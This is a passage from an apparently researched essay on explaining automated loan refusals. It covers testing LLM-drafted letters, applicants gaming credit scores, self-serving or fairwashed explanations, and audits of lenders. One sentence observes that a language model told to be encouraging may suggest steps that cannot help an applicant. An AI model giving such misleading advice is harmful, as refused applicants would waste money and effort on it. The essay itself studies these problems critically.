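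In the first chatbot, the language model only interpreted the question and chose a calculation. Ordinary software then ran that calculation on the model that had scored Alex. The same division of work would suit refusal letters, because it keeps the language model from making up figures.

### Testing the letter before sending it

A lender can test the advice in every letter automatically:

1. The decision software lists every sufficient reason for the refusal and searches for a change that leads to approval.
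2. The language model drafts the letter from those results.
3. A separate program reads the finished letter and lists each change it recommends, with its figures. Staff check a sample by hand, because this program can also make mistakes.
4. The decision software runs the application again with those changes and their predictable side effects, and leaves everything else as it was. If the letter offers several options, it tests each one separately.
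5. The software also tries a slightly smaller change. If that works as well, the letter asks too much of the applicant.
6. If the letter fails, the language model redrafts it. After a second failure, the lender sends a standard letter with the figures from step 1.

With the extra rule about credit applications, the tests for the applicant in the example would look like this:

| Change tested | Score | Recent applications | Result |
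|---|---|---|---|
| Card at 48 percent | 8.0 | 3 (too many) | Refused |
| Card at 58 percent, one application fewer | 8.0 | 2 | Approved |
| Card at 59 percent, one application fewer | 7.9 | 2 | Refused |
| Six months without new applications | 8.05 | 0 | Approved |

The first draft would fail even though high card utilisation was a true reason for the refusal. The second and fourth changes could both go in the letter. The tests apply only to the lender's current model, so the applicant still needs protection if the model changes before she returns.

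If a language model makes the decision, one test isn't enough. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can give different answers to the same input. The lender should therefore enter the altered application in, say, 20 new conversations, none of which contains the original refusal. If the model would approve it only 80 percent of the time, the chance that all 20 tests end in approval is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. If the results are mixed, the applicant's original refusal may also have been partly due to chance, which is a bigger problem than the wording of the lender's letter.

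Sometimes step 1 will find no change that works. In the three benefit systems, between 45 and 86 percent of the possible refusals with several reasons depended on facts a person can't change, such as citizenship. When no change would work, the letter should tell the person that nothing she can do now would make her eligible. A lender or agency needs to build this rule into its software, because a language model told to be encouraging and suggest doable steps may suggest some even when none would help.

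## Preventing applicants from gaming the score

A letter can pass all these tests and still lead the lender to approve someone who is no more likely to repay than before. The applicant in the example owes 4,000 euros on a card with a limit of 5,000. If she repays 1,600 euros, her card utilisation falls to 48 percent and she scores 8. She would get the same result if her bank instead raised her limit to about 8,330 euros, as long as the request didn't count as a credit application. But she would still owe 4,000 euros, and she could borrow more.

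*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) defines gaming as a change that alters the model's prediction but not the outcome the model is meant to predict. Improvement alters the outcome itself, which here is whether the applicant repays. Gaming in this sense requires neither a lie nor intent, since the higher limit is real and she may have asked for it without thinking of the loan.

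The advice to bring utilisation down to 48 percent can produce either result. Suppose that 100 refused applicants follow it (all the figures here are invented). Sixty repay some of their debt, and 90 percent of them then meet their loan payments. The other 40 only get their credit limits raised, and 60 percent of them meet their payments. Overall, 54 + 24 = 78 percent meet their payments. If the lender needs 85 percent to cover its costs, it loses money on the group. The 60 who reduced their debt were good customers, but the lender can't tell them apart from the other 40 by their scores.

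Other ways of reaching the cut-off are harder to classify.

| What she does | New score | Likely effect on repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Repays 1,600 euros from savings | 8.0 | Better, because she owes less, though she has less in reserve |
| Gets her limit raised | 8.0 | None, or worse if she then borrows more |
| Repays 1,600 euros with money borrowed from her sister | 8.0 | Little, because she owes as much as before |
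| Makes no credit applications for six months | 8.05 | Unclear |

The last option is the easiest for her, but its effect depends on why she applied for credit three times. If she was short of money, the applications were a sign of the problem, and stopping them wouldn't solve it. But someone who manages for six months without new credit may well be in a better financial position than she was.

### A game between the lender and its applicants

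Researchers study this problem as a game called strategic classification. In the version Hardt and colleagues introduced in *Strategic Classification* (2015), the decision-maker first commits to a rule. Each person then changes her features if approval is worth more to her than the money and effort required. The decision-maker foresees this, so it picks the rule that will work best after people have responded, even if another rule fits its past data better.

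Hardt and colleagues prove that no efficient method is likely to find even a nearly optimal rule for every possible pattern of costs. For one natural class of costs, however, the decision-maker can get as close to the optimum as it likes, even with only a sample of past cases.

Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, work out a case simple enough to apply to the loan. If a score adds up points and each unit of a feature has a fixed cost, people change whichever feature gives them the most points for their money. The most anyone can profitably add to her score is

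S = β × the largest value of wⱼ / αⱼ

Here β is what approval is worth to her, wⱼ is the number of points for each unit of feature j, and αⱼ is what a unit costs her. Suppose approval is worth 300 euros, and lowering her utilisation by getting a limit raised costs 20 euros in fees and trouble per percentage point. Each percentage point adds 0.1 points to her score, so S is 300 × 0.1 / 20 = 1.5. If the lender raises its cut-off from 8 to 9.5, everyone who would have scored at least 8 without trying to raise their score can still get approved, and nobody else finds reaching the new cut-off worth the cost.

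The lender then approves the same people it would have approved if nobody gamed the score. But an applicant with a true score of 8.5 now has to game it by a full point to get a loan she deserved anyway. If she doesn't know how, or thinks it's dishonest, the lender refuses her. The calculation assumes that gaming is equally hard for everyone. If some people can do it more easily, the higher cut-off favours them.

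This version of the game treats every response as gaming. Shrivastava and colleagues also consider responses that partly improve people, and give credit utilisation as an example of a feature that applicants adjust. They prove that, in a model with one feature, the best cut-off then lies between the ordinary one and the gaming-proof one, here between 8 and 9.5. However, they assume that people who move to a new feature value will repay as often as people who already had that value. In the invented example, this would assign a 90 percent repayment rate to the 40 people who only raised their limits. A lender would need to check the assumption before relying on a cut-off below 9.5.

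### Recommending changes that improve repayment

To recommend only changes that make repayment more likely, the lender has to know what causes people to repay. In its records, customers with low utilisation may repay more often, but this may be because careful people both keep their balances low and pay on time. In that case, lowering the applicant's balance would raise her chance of repaying by less than the lender would expect from its records.

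Miller, Milli and Hardt proved in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020) that any procedure for designing rules that encourage improvement must also solve a problem of causal inference, that is, work out what affects what. A lender could do this by experiment, for instance by sending different advice to random groups of refused applicants and comparing how many later repay. It would have to lend to some people it would otherwise refuse.

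König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup built a method for giving advice on this idea in 2023, called improvement-focused causal recourse. Ordinary methods look for the easiest action that leads to approval. Theirs looks for the easiest action that makes the person likely to succeed:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to Pr(the person repays, given her features x and action a) ≥ p

With p at 85 percent, the method would not recommend a higher card limit, because that would not change her chance of repaying. It might recommend paying down the debt, or a step the formula doesn't include, such as setting up automatic payments. A step outside the formula could leave her score at 4.8, and the lender would refuse her again. König and colleagues note that the method reverses the decision with high probability if the model is accurate, so the lender needs an accurate model as well as good causal knowledge.

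### When the lender refits its model

If many people game a feature, it stops predicting what it used to. König and colleagues describe a company that uses a model to choose software engineers for interview. The model has learned that good candidates tend to have either a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. A rejected candidate could follow advice based on the model by taking a degree, which would teach her something, or by installing a tool that automatically adds activity to her GitHub record every day. If many candidates use such tools, the company's next model will learn to ignore GitHub activity and will reject the people who followed the advice this way.

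König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if it still works after the company has refitted the model to data that include people who followed it. They trace failures to features that are effects of the outcome rather than causes. GitHub activity, for example, results from being a good engineer, whereas a degree helps someone become one.

Researchers tested three methods of advising applicants in five artificial settings and one based on college admissions, where the model predicted students' first-year grades. They then refitted the models on data that came partly from people who had followed the advice, who made up a third of it. With ordinary counterfactuals, acceptance in the college setting fell by nearly 80 percent after refitting. It fell just as far with causal recourse, which accounts for side effects among features but still aims to change the prediction. With improvement-focused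 advice, acceptance didn't fall in any setting.

The researchers made the effect easier to change than the cause in every setting, so the first two methods always recommended changing the effect. The results show how badly such advice can fail, but not how often it would fail with real lenders.

Advice to change causes can fail too. In another example from the paper, a company accepts everyone with a degree, and 55 percent of them are qualified. It refuses people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, who tend to be less able to work independently. If these people all get degrees, only about 18 percent of them become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the data, fewer than half the people with degrees are qualified, and the refitted model refuses everyone with a degree, including those who already had one. An adviser who required a good chance of becoming qualified would not have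 recommended the degree.

König and colleagues also cite a finding by Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2024) that offering recourse typically makes even the best possible model less accurate. This can happen without any gaming, because the advice moves people who were easy to judge closer to the cut-off, where they are harder to judge. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying, and 100 refused applicants each have a 20 percent chance. Refusing them is a mistake in 20 cases. If they all follow advice that raises their chance to 55 percent, the lender approves them and is wrong in 45 cases.

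The 45 defaults harm both the lender and the people who default. But 55 people now get a loan and repay it, so lower accuracy doesn't show that the advice did more harm than good. If the 100 applicants had gamed the score instead, their chance of repaying would have stayed at 20 percent, and the lender would have been wrong about 80 of them. Advice that aimed for a 90 percent chance would reduce the mistakes to 10 in 100, though fewer people could follow it.

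*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a lender's model settles down if the lender keeps refitting it as people try to raise their scores, for example by opening dummy credit-card accounts. In each round of the simulation, people choose the action with the best balance of points and effort, and the lender refits its model to the results. On partly artificial loan data, the model settled quickly if people responded weakly but never settled if they responded strongly. On data from 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, it always settled within a few rounds. Adjusting the model in small steps was slower but steadier.

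Avasarala and colleagues found that a model that allowed for people's responses did better than one that ignored them, and that its advantage grew as the responses got stronger. But no real customers responded to either model. For the Taiwanese data, the researchers calculated the outcomes with another model instead of using the recorded defaults, so the results depend on whether their assumptions about cause and effect are right.

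Refitting more quickly may make gaming worse. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, modelled populations of lenders and borrowers, each of which gradually copies whatever works. In this model, faster adaptation by the lenders could lead to a state in which unqualified borrowers mostly game the system. The result is mathematical and was not based on data, but it is a reason not to treat frequent refitting as a safe default.

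### Evidence from Kenya and Colombia

The best field evidence comes from an experiment in Nairobi. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built a smartphone app modelled on those Kenyan lenders use to score borrowers by their calls and texts. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants cash instead. One weekly challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings, about ten dollars, if the app predicted that the participant had a high income.

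The researchers first paid people to change one behaviour at a time, to measure how easily each could be changed. Payment affected the number of texts people sent 49 times as strongly as the number of people they called during working hours. The researchers then compared a standard rule with one that gave less weight to easily changed behaviours.

Some participants learned only what the app was trying to guess. Others saw the whole formula in words and had sliders for trying out different numbers. In an example from the 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the formula started at 200 shillings, subtracted one for every ten texts sent and added five for every ten calls made. The table shows the typical error in the weekly payment, in dollars, averaged over all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

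| Rule | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Allows for gaming | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23 percent. Replacing a secret standard rule with a disclosed one designed to account for gaming would increase error by only 9.3 percent, so the redesign removed more than half of the increase caused by disclosure.

Two features of the experiment limit what a lender can learn from it. The app guessed poorly even before anyone gamed it, because phone use accounted for only about 3 percent of the differences in income. And nobody could become richer by making more calls, so every response was gaming. With loans, some responses would be real improvements, whatever the motive. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania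 in which people gave qualifying for a larger loan as one of their main reasons for saving in digital accounts.

Colombia's government used a poverty score to decide which households qualified for benefits such as health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined how many households received each score. Around the time the government released the formula to local officials, an abrupt jump in the number of households appeared exactly at the eligibility threshold. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive.

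Camacho and Conover's 2010 version adds that officials held more interviews around local elections and that some households' scores were deliberately lowered. According to Björkegren and colleagues, the manipulation amounted to 7 percent of the national health and social security budget. They also repeat anecdotes from the study about people hiding assets or borrowing and lending children.

Much of this was corruption by officials who could alter the records, not the result of explaining decisions to applicants, so keeping the formula from households would not have prevented it. If households had known their own answers and scores, they might have been able to report officials who changed them, though some would not have wanted to, since a lower score brought them benefits.

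### Whether gaming justifies secrecy

Decision-makers often keep their rules secret to make them harder to game, and the Kenyan results show that secrecy can work. But participants in that study saw the whole formula and could test it with sliders. A refusal letter that tells an applicant one way to get approved reveals far less, and neither the Kenyan nor the Colombian study measured how much gaming such a letter would cause.

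Secrecy also doesn't stop people from responding. When the Kenyan participants had to guess the formula, 61 percent of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the wrong direction, compared with 26 percent when they could see it. Most of the individual estimates were too uncertain to rely on, so the first figure may reflect little more than random guessing, but that still wastes people's effort.

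An honest loan applicant could easily make the same mistake. Suppose she thinks a lower card limit will make her look careful, and asks her bank to cut it from 5,000 to 4,500 euros. Her debt is unchanged, so her utilisation rises to 89 percent and her score falls from 4.8 to 3.9. Someone with inside knowledge, such as from a cousin who works at a bank, would know to ask for a higher limit instead.

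*Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) studies this kind of unequal knowledge. In its model, nobody sees the rule, and people infer it from what happened to others in their own group, so groups with different experiences learn different things about it. Efthymiou and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bechavod and colleagues, which found that when groups differ in certain ways, the best rule for the decision-maker can lead people to make changes that worsen their true outcomes.

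People can also game a question without knowing how the answer counts. Björkegren and colleagues describe a study in which officials added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. In a later survey, people underreported them by 16 percent to seem poorer. Applicants can do the same on a lender's application form, because they see the questions even if the lender hides the points for each feature.

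The case for secrecy is therefore strongest when a feature is easy to change, has little effect on repayment and is hard to replace. Even then, it only supports withholding the exact number of points. The applicant still needs to know that the feature counted so that she can spot an error. Nor does it justify withholding advice that would make her more likely to repay, since the lender also gains if she follows it.

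### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy is to score something closer to the cause. In the example, the lender could deduct 2 points for every 1,000 euros owed on the card, instead of 0.1 points for each percentage point of utilisation. The applicant's score would still be 4.8, and repaying 1,600 euros would still bring it to 8, but a higher limit would no longer change it. Borrowing from her sister to repay the card would still raise her score, because the lender can't see that debt.

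A drawback of this change is that the new formula would treat 4,000 euros of debt the same way whether the limit was 5,000 or 20,000, even though a bank's willingness to offer a high limit may be useful information about a customer. König and colleagues warn that dropping every feature that is only an effect could make predictions much less accurate. Björkegren and colleagues instead reduced the weight of easily changed behaviours, so that a useful but manipulable feature could still affect the score.

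They also show that a feature can become more informative when people try to change it, if those who can change it most easily are the ones the decision-maker wants to accept. For example, a recent credit limit increase is a good sign if banks raise limits only for customers in good financial health, but not if they raise them for anyone who asks.

As a second remedy, the lender could check how the applicant brought her utilisation down. She could send a card statement showing both her balance and her limit. Suppose these checks catch 30 of the 40 people in the invented example who only had their limits raised. The lender would then approve 70 people, of whom 54 + 6 = 60 would repay, or 86 percent instead of 78.

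Checks can also go wrong. If the lender mistakenly turned away 6 of the 60 people who had reduced their debt, its repayment rate would still be about 85 percent. The lender would barely notice the difference, so it has little reason to look for the mistake unless those people can challenge the decision. Each further check also requires more from the applicant. To rule out a loan from her sister, the lender would need to see her bank statements, which is intrusive for a fairly small gain.

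Couto and colleagues compared better detection of gaming with better advice. Without either, lenders in their model tended to become strict, and borrowers who would have repaid anyway had to spend a lot to prove it. Detecting more gaming reduced this burden. When detection was imperfect, as it usually is, offering recourse could steer many unqualified borrowers towards real improvement. In one scenario, this set off a cycle in which lenders relaxed their standards, more borrowers gamed them, and lenders became strict again, which led borrowers to improve again.

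The third remedy is partial disclosure. The lender could write that it would have approved the applicant if she had owed 2,400 euros or less on her card, without mentioning utilisation or the number of points. This is true, and it directs her to the change that makes her more likely to repay. But used alone, partial disclosure favours people who know how the formula works. If the formula still uses utilisation, they can get approved by raising their limits, while those who rely on the letter have to pay off 1,600 euros.

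It works better combined with one of the other two. If the lender scores the debt itself or checks the statement, the letter describes the rule the lender actually applies, so the lender has little left to hide. The same wording would suit a promise by the lender to honour its advice. If the lender promised to approve anyone with utilisation of 48 percent, it would have to accept all 40 people who only raised their limits. It would not have to accept them if the promise were based on a debt of 2,400 euros.

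Waiting six months is the hardest option to settle this way. If the lender finds that people who stop applying for credit become no more likely to repay, it should give recent applications less weight instead of not telling applicants about the option. Until the lender has checked this, it has no good reason to treat an applicant who waits as gaming the system.

### What explanations reveal about the model and its data

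Several explanations together can reveal the whole rule. The applicant could get approved by changing only her income, her utilisation or her time in the job, and these three options show how those features trade off against one another. A fourth option, utilisation of 58 percent with one fewer application, involves the remaining feature, and the four together determine the boundary between approval and refusal. If the letter also gives her score and the cut-off, she can work out the points for every feature, because each option must add the 3.2 points she lacks.

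One person would rarely receive all four, but applicants could pool their letters, and a competitor could submit invented applications to collect more. A model with hundreds of features would take far more letters to reconstruct, and if it consists of decision trees, each letter describes only a small part of it. The lender can limit the risk by offering each applicant only the one or two options that suit her best and by watching for unusual numbers of similar applications.

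Explanations can also reveal other customers' data. If a search of approved customers' records returns one unchanged, a letter might tell the applicant that she would have been approved with an income of 3,150 euros, a card debt of 1,870 euros and eleven years in her job. In a small town, she might recognise a neighbour from those details. The lender can avoid this by mentioning only the features she would need to change, giving the limit for each instead of another person's exact figure, and rejecting any profile that matches a customer's record.

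## Detecting explanations that serve the decision-maker

A lender that protects its model by listing only one or two options in each letter also chooses what the applicant learns about her refusal. In the example, it can truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of 4,000 euros, card utilisation of 48 percent or 8.4 years in her job. If the letter mentions income, she may look for better-paid work. If it mentions utilisation, she may repay 1,600 euros. If it mentions only her job, she will probably give up, because she would have to stay in it for over six more years.

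The lender may care which of these she does. If it also issued her credit card, it earns interest on the 4,000 euros she owes and would lose some of that interest if she repaid. If it doesn't want her as a customer, it can mention the job. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) lists three motives for choosing a self-serving explanation: avoiding liability, promoting the organisation's own beliefs and making money. In all three cases the explanation can be technically correct.

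An explanation can also serve the lender merely by calming the applicant. Metikoš (2025) warns in *A Procedural Sedative* that the right to an explanation may placate people with information that doesn't help them contest a decision. Langer and Valera's experiment supports this concern: readers rated a refusal as more just when it came with reasons, even though no model had assessed the applications.

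### How much room there is to choose

With hundreds of features, a decision-maker has far more than three options. Goethals and colleagues ran ten counterfactual methods on one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One found no counterfactual. Among the other nine, one changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, another only other investments, and a third all 14 features, including sex. An organisation can therefore include or leave out almost any feature by switching methods. It can also adjust a method's settings, or rerun a randomised method until it gives a convenient answer.

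Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person in the German credit data. They argue that this variety is harmless or even useful when both sides want the same thing, as when engineers look for faults in their own model. But a lender and a refused applicant who suspects discrimination want opposite things, and the lender can pick whichever explanation is hardest to challenge. Bordt and colleagues add that a complicated model's decision has no single true reason that an outsider could require the lender to give.

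Their conclusion that such explanations are trivial or harmful when the parties have opposing interests seems too strong for recourse. A lender that wants reliable borrowers gains if the applicant pays down her debt and applies again. She can also test a counterfactual by acting on it, even if no single counterfactual is the true reason for the decision. The argument is much more convincing when the lender has something to hide.

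### Hiding a bad reason

A decision-maker with a discriminatory model can present a fairer model as the explanation for its decisions. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this practice and automated it. They trained a model on US census data to predict who earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, then imagined a group of people suing over its decisions. A program searched for short lists of if-then rules that mostly gave the same answers as the model but treated men and women more equally. The best list agreed with the model for 91 percent of the group. The gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions was 13 percentage points under the model and 6 under the list.

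Explaining individual decisions was even easier. For each of the 2,634 rejected women tested, the program found a list that gave the same answer as the model and showed no gap among similar people.

The list made for the suing group matched decisions about people outside it slightly less well, which might have revealed that it was misleading. But Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that such substitutes can also justify later decisions and those of other models. Someone who had all the decisions would still notice that the list was wrong for 9 people in 100. That alone wouldn't prove bad faith, because an honest summary of a complicated model can be wrong as often.

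In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) altered the model, not the explanation method. Wachter and colleagues' search, like several others, can get stuck at a poor solution, and where it stops depends on where it starts. Slack and colleagues trained neural networks on which the search stopped at about equally large changes for men and women when it started from a person's own details. When it started from slightly different details, such as a man's age plus half a year, it found a much smaller change. A lender could make that adjustment for men only, and an auditor running the ordinary search would see no difference between the groups.

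On German credit data, the adjustment roughly halved the change men needed under all four search methods. On data about crime in US communities, it made the change 20 times smaller with Wachter and colleagues' search and two to five times smaller with the other three. The models were at most about three percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones.

The manipulation works because the search for an explanation can stop before it finds the easiest change. When the search started from a randomly altered point, the 20-fold advantage almost disappeared, although the model trained for that test was also less accurate. Ustun and colleagues' solver, which finds the easiest permitted action, would find the easier change for men. But it handles only models that add up points, and Slack and colleagues tested their attack only on neural networks.

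### Why one person can't tell

An auditor might detect these methods by examining many decisions, but the applicant has only one letter. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare her to someone turned away from a nightclub. A bouncer who refuses people because of their skin colour can claim the reason is their white shoes, and the person refused can't disprove this without seeing someone else in white shoes get in.

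"Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem" (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2020) proves that a remote user can never detect from one explanation that a decision-maker is hiding discrimination. The decision-maker first makes the discriminatory decision, then explains it with a different rule that ignores the forbidden features and gives the user the same answer. Such a rule always exists. Half of all yes-or-no rules that ignore those features would work, because reversing the answers of any rule that refuses the user produces one that accepts her. The explanation fits both her details and the decision, and she can't check anything else.

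Suppose the lender secretly refuses everyone born abroad, including the applicant. It can still cite her card utilisation, because her score is 4.8. If she repays 1,600 euros, raises her score to 8 and is refused again, the lender can claim that it has raised its cut-off. To expose the lender, she would need to find someone born in the country who had the same four features, applied at the same time and got the loan.

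Le Merrer and Trédan estimated how many such pairs a tester would have to try. They trained neural networks on the German credit data, took real profiles and swapped in other people's employment, age, sex and marital status, and foreign-worker status. This changed the decision in 4.25 percent of cases. If a share q of pairs exposes the lender, the chance that n pairs include at least one of them is

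1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A tester needs 107 pairs for a 99 percent chance of exposing the model. Changing only sex and marital status exposed it in 0.27 percent of pairs, so a tester who changed only those would need 1,704. (The paper gives 160 and 2,555, which are the numbers for a 99.9 percent chance.) A lender can also block anyone who submits many similar applications, and the monitoring that protects its model from being copied would do this.

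A person can still catch a lender that uses wrong facts about her or contradicts itself. CK became suspicious of Dun & Bradstreet because the score it gave her didn't fit what it had told the phone company.

### What an auditor can see

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked whether an auditor with more access would be better at detecting cherry-picking. They call an explanation cherry-picked if the same method could have produced one that ranks higher by the provider's own criterion.

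The definition works only if the provider fixes its criterion beforehand. In the loan example, a lender that promises to report the fewest changes can mention income, utilisation or time in the job, since each is a single change. If it promises to report the nearest change, it has to mention utilisation. But if it then measures typical spread among applicants whose card habits are more alike, income becomes the nearest change, and the lender can report that instead without technically breaking its promise.

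Hinns and colleagues tested this on census data. An imaginary provider ran a search ten times per person and avoided results that changed sex, marital status or family relationship. When the provider had promised the closest result, an auditor with its full code could see that it sometimes reported another. When it had promised the fewest changes, the auditor saw nothing wrong in the first ten cases, and only 8 of the first 100 showed that the provider had broken its promise.

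An auditor with less access was less likely to detect that a provider had selected its explanations. If the provider doesn't disclose its random seeds, which are the numbers that fix a program's chance choices, ordinary variation can hide the selection. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the explanations that avoided sensitive features changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted ones. An auditor who judged them by that measure would have preferred the provider that kept sensitive features out of its explanations.

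An explanation may leave out sensitive features for an innocent reason, because good advice omits what a person can't change. A letter that never mentions sex could therefore come from a lender that discriminates or from one that only wants to give useful advice. An auditor looking for discrimination needs a separate search that lets those features change.

False explanations may be easier to catch than selective ones. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated an older attack that alters a discriminatory model so that the explanation methods SHAP and LIME list harmless features as the important ones. A new measure called AXE always rated the correct explanations above the manipulated ones, but this doesn't guarantee that it will detect other attacks. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that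 any explanation method meeting certain natural conditions will fail to distinguish a fair model from an unfair one for some models and datasets.

### Comparing the safeguards

Neither the applicant nor an auditor can reliably detect selection afterwards, so Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting the decision-maker's choices beforehand. The table compares this with three other safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses | Who must act |
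|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the method in advance | A method or criterion chosen to suit the result | A model trained to look fair | A regulator or industry body sets the method, and the lender follows it |
| Logging explanations | Contradictory letters and patterns in what the lender leaves out | Searches the lender runs outside the log | The lender keeps the log, and an outsider makes sure nobody alters it |
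| Comparing letters with the model | False statements about what would have brought approval | True but self-serving choices | A regulator, or an expert for a court |
| Pooling letters | Letters that can't all be true | Most selective explanations | Applicants, journalists or a consumer group |

For banking, Hinns and colleagues suggest common standards that cover the ranking criterion, the permitted changes, the search method and the random seeds. A lender could still secretly break these standards. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with cryptography. The lender first publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one model without revealing the model. With each explanation, it sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the lender ran the agreed method on that model but reveals nothing else about the model. The lender and the customer each supply part of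 the random number the method uses, so the lender can't keep rerunning the method until it gets an explanation it likes.

In tests, the lender's computer took up to 90 seconds to produce a proof with the standard method, and the customer's took 0.12 seconds to check it. But the models were small, and the explanations were LIME feature attributions, which are poor guides to recourse. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that the system can't stop a lender from committing to a model trained to produce innocent-looking explanations.

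A useful log would record the applicant's data, the model version, every explanation the search returned and the one the lender sent. Suppose it shows that for 200 of 1,000 refused applicants, being born in the country would have been enough for approval, and that no letter mentioned this. Leaving it out of one letter could be ordinary good advice, but leaving it out of 200 is a reason to investigate the model. However, the lender could leave searches out of the log. As Hinns and colleagues point out, an auditor who reproduces a recorded search learns that it could have produced the explanation, but not whether the lender tried other searches first.

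Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can enter data into the model should ignore the explanations and test the model directly. That is good advice for finding discrimination, but testing the model this way doesn't show whether a particular letter was true, and an applicant may have spent 1,600 euros because of that letter. A regulator can check a letter by entering the change it recommended and seeing whether the model approves the application.

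The model in the test must be the one the lender uses on customers. Lenders usually know when an audit is taking place and could behave better during it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that hides the auditor's questions from the provider. Hiding them makes manipulation easier to detect afterwards, and the protocol requires no changes to the model. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes fairness auditing as an arms race between faking compliance and detecting it, so no single protocol is likely to solve the problem.

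Refused applicants could pool their letters and look for contradictions, but this can take an enormous number of cases. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves this for explanations that describe the model's behaviour only for people similar to the recipient. To check one, a group needs decisions about several people to whom it applies. If each explanation covers one applicant in a million, the chance that a particular member's explanation also covers someone else in a group of 1,000 is only about 0.1 percent. The paper concludes that groups of users, even with help from a non-profit organisation, are never in a position to audit such explanations.

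Pooling works better when a letter makes a broad claim. Suppose the lender gives a range for each of the four features and says it approves everyone who falls within all four. One refused applicant who falls within all four would disprove that claim. So ranges are easier to check than single values, as well as easier to understand.

Pooling can also expose a lie about the type of model. If the lender adds up points, 1,000 euros of monthly income must be worth the same number of percentage points of utilisation for everybody, so two letters that imply different rates can't both describe that formula. Some applicants may only want to find out whether the lender discriminates. *XAudit* (2022) found that explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs to make to a model, but left open what happens when the explanations are wrong.

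### Whether checks only cause delay

Most of these safeguards need an outsider with time and expertise. Metikoš objects that the data-protection authorities and courts that review trade-secret claims under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling are already overwhelmed, and expects companies to use this step to "delay, delay, delay". That is plausible, given that CK's case took more than five years. Metikoš also complains that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. This overstates the gap in the law, since the Court requires the company to explain the procedure it actually applied, but a refused applicant can verify only that the company gave an explanation, not that it is accurate.

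Metikoš would prefer laws that require models simple enough to explain reliably and give critical outsiders as much access as possible. With the four-feature formula, anyone who had the points and the cut-off could check a letter in a minute. If a lender won't disclose its formula, a regulator can save time by sampling letters instead of waiting for complaints. If 1 percent of a lender's letters are false, a random sample of 300 will include at least one false letter 95 percent of the time. Software can run the comparison, so staff need to examine only the letters that fail. But the people who received false letters benefit only if the regulator makes the lender find them and reopen their cases.

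Promising to honour its advice would give the lender a reason to be truthful even if nobody audits it. Suppose it secretly refuses everyone born abroad but promises one such applicant a loan if her credit utilisation is 48 percent. Once she meets that condition, it must either approve her or break a written commitment that she can take to court. The lender could still avoid lending to applicants born abroad by promising them approval only after 8.4 years in the same job. A regulator would have to compare the options the lender offers to different groups to catch that.

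## Explaining a decision so that errors can be challenged

Even an honest lender can refuse someone it should have approved. In the loan example, suppose the credit bureau sent the lender an old card balance of 4,000 euros, but the applicant owed 2,250 euros on the day of the decision. With the correct balance, her utilisation would have been 45 percent instead of 80, and her score would have been 8.3 instead of 4.8. She already qualified without changing her finances, so she needs to contest the refusal instead of seeking recourse.

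Advice to repay 1,600 euros helps her only if it leads her to notice the old balance. Otherwise she may repay the money and owe only 650 euros. If the bureau then keeps sending the old figure, the lender will refuse her again.

Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt relative to her income. A counterfactual about that ratio would reveal the mistake. But such mistakes tend to be random, so the bank can't know which counterfactual to send her. Huang and Grote think it would be easier for the bank to ask her to confirm what it has on file, then rerun the application if anything is wrong.

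### What makes a refusal wrong

Wrong data is only one way for a decision to go wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König define a wrong decision by the decision-maker's own aims. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't know who they are, so it accepts some risk, for instance by lending to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 85 percent. They compare three decisions:

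| Decision | The lender approves if | It depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Right in hindsight | She would repay | What actually happens |
| Right on the evidence | Her true chance of repaying, given her features x, is above 85 percent | Her true features |
| The decision the lender made | The model's estimate of that chance, given the recorded features x̃, is above 85 percent | The lender's records and its model |

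The paper calls the first "normatively correct" and the second "epistemically correct". A person can contest the lender's actual decision if it differs from either.

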